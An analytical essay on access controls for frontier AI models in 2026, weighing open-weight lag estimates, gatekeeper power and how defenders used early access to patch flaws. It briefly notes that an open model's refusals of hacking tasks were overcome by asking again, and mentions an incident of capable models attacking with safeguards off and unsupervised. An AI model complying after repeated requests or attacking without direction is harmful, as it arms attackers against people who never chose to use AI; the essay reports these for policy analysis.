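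Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes the related prediction that other countries would build on Chinese open-weight models if the United States restricted its own. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and users have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures are measured, though a download doesn't show that anyone uses the model. The prediction is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because universities and small governments will still want free models they can adapt to their own languages.

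Even with open weights, a government with no AI chips depends on a foreign data centre to run the strongest models. Hosted models may therefore serve it well, as long as no one cuts off its access.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June. Within a day, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) covered the European reaction under the headline "wake-up call". Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported the European Commission's warning that the US controls should not discriminate. Americans had lost the models too at that point, so the unequal treatment began only two weeks later, when Mythos 5 came back for US institutions but not for allied ones. One company, Legion LegalTech, went to court.

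Gomes accepts that restrictions would do less damage if governments paired them with an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. More people would then stay on services where someone can see misuse, though those determined to avoid oversight would still leave. This seems the best reply to the displacement argument, but it still leaves countries dependent on foreign providers. Gomes cites Stanford's finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, but argues that a country sending its data to a foreign provider depends on that provider whatever the price.

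### Who controls the gate?

A gatekeeper can also use its position to gain power. Brookings warns that if a handful of closed providers dominated American AI, they could shape regulation to keep new companies out. On a smaller scale, controlling access to Mythos gave Anthropic a head start in selling security products built on it. Even people who never apply for access can be affected, since fewer suppliers can mean higher prices and less choice about whose values a model reflects.

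In 2026 the government sometimes decided who got access. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving customers one at a time during GPT-5.6's limited launch. AsiaOne reported Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that appointees were choosing who got the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight". A government with this power can reward friendly companies and punish critics without giving a reason. There is no proof that it did so here, but secret criteria would make it hard to find out.

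OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, saying only that the company had told the government about its partners' participation. OpenAI still objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". It accepted the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad launch. OpenAI itself gives vetted customers capabilities that it withholds from the public, so its complaint was mainly about the government controlling access.

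The opposing argument is that uncontrolled spread arms many attackers. Suppose one person in a million would use a strong hacking model to attack someone. The expected number of attackers is then 0.01 among 10,000 vetted users, but 100 among 100 million people who can download and run the model. Many of the others would use it for defence, but they have to find and fix every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. The attacks also harm many people who never chose to use AI.

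The Hugging Face attack makes this danger easier to take seriously, because it showed what capable models could do with their safeguards off and nobody directing them. OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common as capable models spread. Artzi sees good arguments for open models but accepts that safeguards are worth having even if they sometimes fail. He compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. He adds that it helps victims to have a responsible company to turn to, as Hugging Face did. He also doubts that open models can pay for themselves, because training them costs far more in hardware and energy than ordinary open-source software does. If Chinese developers do rely on distillation, some of their free models depend on work that closed companies paid for.

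These arguments are about different dangers, so neither refutes the other. I expect abuses by a few powerful gatekeepers to be rarer but larger than the attacks many people would carry out if access were wide.

The case for restricting access is strongest where a mistake would be permanent, because a legislature can later lift the restrictions or replace whoever controls access, but nobody can recall model weights once they are released. That case depends on courts or legislators being able to overrule whoever controls access in practice. In June the government lifted its controls before any court had ruled on them.

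### Which costs could better rules remove?

Even a well-designed restriction imposes some of these burdens, but others came from how companies and officials managed access in 2026.

| Who pays | Cost of restriction itself | Cost of poor design |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Sensitive logs go to an outside company | No quick approval during an attack |
| Researchers and auditors | No permanent copy to modify and retest | Deeper access only by invitation |
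| Other countries | Dependence on a foreign supplier | Cut-offs without notice |
| Competitors and the public | A few organisations decide who gets what | Unpublished criteria and no outside appeal |

The design faults are fairly easy to fix. Anthropic already publishes the evidence it accepts from applicants to its cyber programme, and the government could do the same for its trusted partners while keeping its hacking benchmark classified. An independent appeals body would need staff and some access to confidential evidence, but it would handle far fewer cases than the vetting teams do. Advance notice of a cutoff is harder to guarantee, since a real emergency may leave no time for it. A government could still promise allies a prompt explanation and, when access returns, the same terms as domestic users.

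Better procedures can't remove the drawbacks in the middle column. A hosted model also needs a working connection, and each answer takes time to arrive. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't wait for a distant data centre or stop navigating when the network fails, so its makers need a model they can install on the drone.

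## How much time do access controls buy, and is it worth having?

A provider can keep a dangerous capability away from attackers only until someone publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download. Controls on hosted models can therefore delay attackers by roughly the open-weight lag at most, which is the time between a capability appearing in the best hosted models and in an open-weight model.

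Leaks shorten the delay, and so can a competitor with different access rules. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, and limited it to members of Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, also a hosted model, 16 days later. Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Ho (2026) notes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*

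### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI mainly compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of 8 points, or four months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the gap at 7 points and three months.

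These figures are imprecise. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the gap.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also combines results from a suite of benchmarks. In May it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It tests models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does, and on attacks against simulated company networks. For each open-weight model, it finds a closed model that did about as well and counts the months between their releases. In July AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the long network attack it only matched one released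 nearly seven months earlier.

The measured lag depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's general measure but only five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks.

The choice of dates also affects the estimated gap. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They seem to have measured the 6 to 7 months from October, when they published, but Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 in August. Measured from the launch, the model was four to five months behind, much closer to AISI's estimate. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

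The latest evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. The two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and neither completed AISI's hardest network. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before publishing it.

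| Estimate (2026) | Model | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for dangerous biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results.

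### What the tests miss

Open models may be further behind in dangerous skills than their general scores suggest. Developers can train for public benchmarks, whereas a real attack is long and unfamiliar. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on many general tests, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest leading models at hacking. AISI's July tests also had no active defenders, so even the hacking scores may overstate the ability of a model that gives up or gets noticed easily.

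However, attackers may get more out of open models than AISI did. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, while a criminal gang could spend months doing so. Open models are also cheap. A full-length run against one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. An attacker who needs only one success may care more about the number of attempts than the average score.

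The comparison also leaves out the classifiers that block much of what attackers want from the closed model. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but it complied when asked again a few times. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open model that is five months behind than from the best hosted one, which is a reason to judge the delay by when a skill becomes available without safeguards.

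### When does it run on a home computer?

The strongest open-weight models still need data-centre chips, so a hosting company can refuse to run them. Models small enough for a home computer take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card do so within a year.

That finding is old for this field, but Epoch's newer scores are consistent with it. In February 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. It scored 144.9 on the ECI, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. A model of that size fits on a good gaming graphics card when compressed, though compression would probably lower the score a little.

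Access controls may therefore delay someone working alone at home for about twice as long as they delay a gang that can rent a server.

### Turning points into months

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising about 14 points a year. If open models are 7 points behind, the delay is

7 points / 14 points per year = 0.5 years

Prices fall during that time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, also from September, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. After *t* years, the cost is therefore

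cost today × 13⁻ᵗ

and 13⁻⁰·⁵ is about 0.28. A job that costs $1,000 on the day a provider restricts its model would cost about $280 six months later. So when the capability escapes the provider's control, more people can afford it than could have at the start.

The frontier rises in jumps, not steadily as this calculation assumes. A new closed model can add several points to the gap at once, even though the open models are no further behind in months. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap that Epoch measured in May would take nearly seven months to close, but Epoch's comparison of dates gave four months. If progress has sped up, the same gap in points means a shorter delay. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend.

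The calculation also assumes that hacking gets cheaper as fast as answering benchmark questions does, and it leaves out the attacker's other expenses, such as servers and money laundering. Most importantly, it assumes that open developers keep up and keep publishing. Better defences against distillation could slow them, and Beijing could stop a release under its proposed export controls.

### Stop the spread or prepare for it?

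In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for stopping the spread of AI that could help terrorists cause mass casualties. They compare it to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which rival powers have worked to keep from terrorists because all of those powers were at risk. They want governments to track advanced chips, secure model weights against theft, and require safeguards on models. Their case is most convincing for engineered pandemics, because a single successful attack could kill millions and no software patch could fix the vulnerability.

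The proposal's weakest premise is that governments can keep capable models as scarce as enriched uranium. Unlike enriched uranium, a model of a given capability gets 13 times cheaper to produce every year, and governments let companies publish its weights. The proposal would need cooperation from China, where several leading developers release their weights. Chip tracking would also become less effective as fewer chips were needed for the same capability.

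Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that controls can delay the spread of AI capabilities but thinks they fail as a lasting strategy. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that a capability is expensive when it first appears and then becomes steadily cheaper, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls to contain it. But while it is still expensive, only a few developers have it, and everyone else can use this period, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for its spread. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders better before models that help design pathogens become widely available.

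Toner's argument depends on the buffer being long enough and on somebody using it. A browser maker can send out a patch in weeks. But a hospital may need years to replace machines the manufacturer no longer updates, so five months makes little difference to the hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, prefer resilience to restriction. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so email filters are a better place to stop phishing than the model. They also worry that limiting AI to a few organizations creates single points of failure. Wide access lets defenders use the same tools as attackers, and there is some evidence that they do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's statement that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security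 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity.

Their weakest premise is that defenders can use AI about as fast as attackers can. Finding a flaw helps an attacker immediately, but a defender has to write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it. It is also hard to see what resilience could make up for a pandemic pathogen that spreads faster than anyone could produce a vaccine.

Toner, like Narayanan and Kapoor, wants most of the effort to go into defence. They disagree mainly about whether a temporary restriction justifies the burden on legitimate users. Even if defenders don't use the delay, it has some value because it postpones attacks, but postponing attacks for a year is worth much less than permanently reducing the number that succeed. The case for restriction therefore depends heavily on what defenders do during the delay.

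### What did defenders do with the time?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, seems to have used its early access well. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that, with Mythos, Mozilla found a 20-year-old bug and made about 14 months' worth of security fixes in 30 days. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and it can send updates directly to users.

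Most open-source projects have far fewer people, and they have fixed vulnerabilities much more slowly. Anthropic scans their code with Mythos and its other models and tells the maintainers what it finds. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched |
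|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model comparable to Mythos 5, by November 4. When the model arrived, 4,458 of the reported flaws had no known patch. Anthropic's models had found nearly 33,000 more possible flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported, mostly because people have to check them first. These figures cover only open-source software. Glasswing's partners found far more flaws in their own systems, but there is no public count of how many they fixed.

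Many of the unpatched flaws may not matter much. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low severity. VulnCheck also found 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, though Anthropic's dashboard gives 629. If VulnCheck is right about the quality of the findings, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but early access also achieved less than the headline numbers suggest.

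AI has not yet made fixing security flaws as easy as finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved. Six flaws are a small sample, and both models are now out of date, but the results suggest that skilled engineers still have to check the patches.

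Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published in the browser's source code but not yet delivered to users. According to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), a user only had to visit a malicious website for the attacker to steal files from their computer. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. If defenders use the delay from access controls to write patches but not to install them, they may end up worse off.

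The usual timetable for disclosing flaws also takes up much of the delay. Under the convention Anthropic follows, a maintainer has 90 days to fix a flaw, and the finder waits about 45 days after the patch before publishing details. If the maintainer finishes just before the deadline, the process takes about 135 days, or four and a half months. That is almost the whole open-weight lag, even when everyone keeps to the schedule.

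### Would a longer delay have helped?

Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October" followed later that month, affecting GitLab and other widely used software. Lambert still largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment.

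The events of October don't settle the matter. A surge in disclosures may mean defenders are finding flaws first, and nobody has shown how much of the accompanying hacking depended on open-weight models. A month without visible disaster was also a short test, since attackers need time to build new tools into their operations.

By a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, another month of delay would have led to about 100 more patches. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched 532 of the reported flaws, or about 3.2 a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 new ones a day. At that patching rate, clearing November's backlog would take almost four years.

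The count misses fixes that Anthropic doesn't know about, and maintainers who deal with the worst flaws first get most of the benefit early. Even so, doubling the rate of patching would have helped these projects as much as doubling the delay. A government that restricts a model to give defenders time should therefore also pay for people to check reports, write patches and get them installed.
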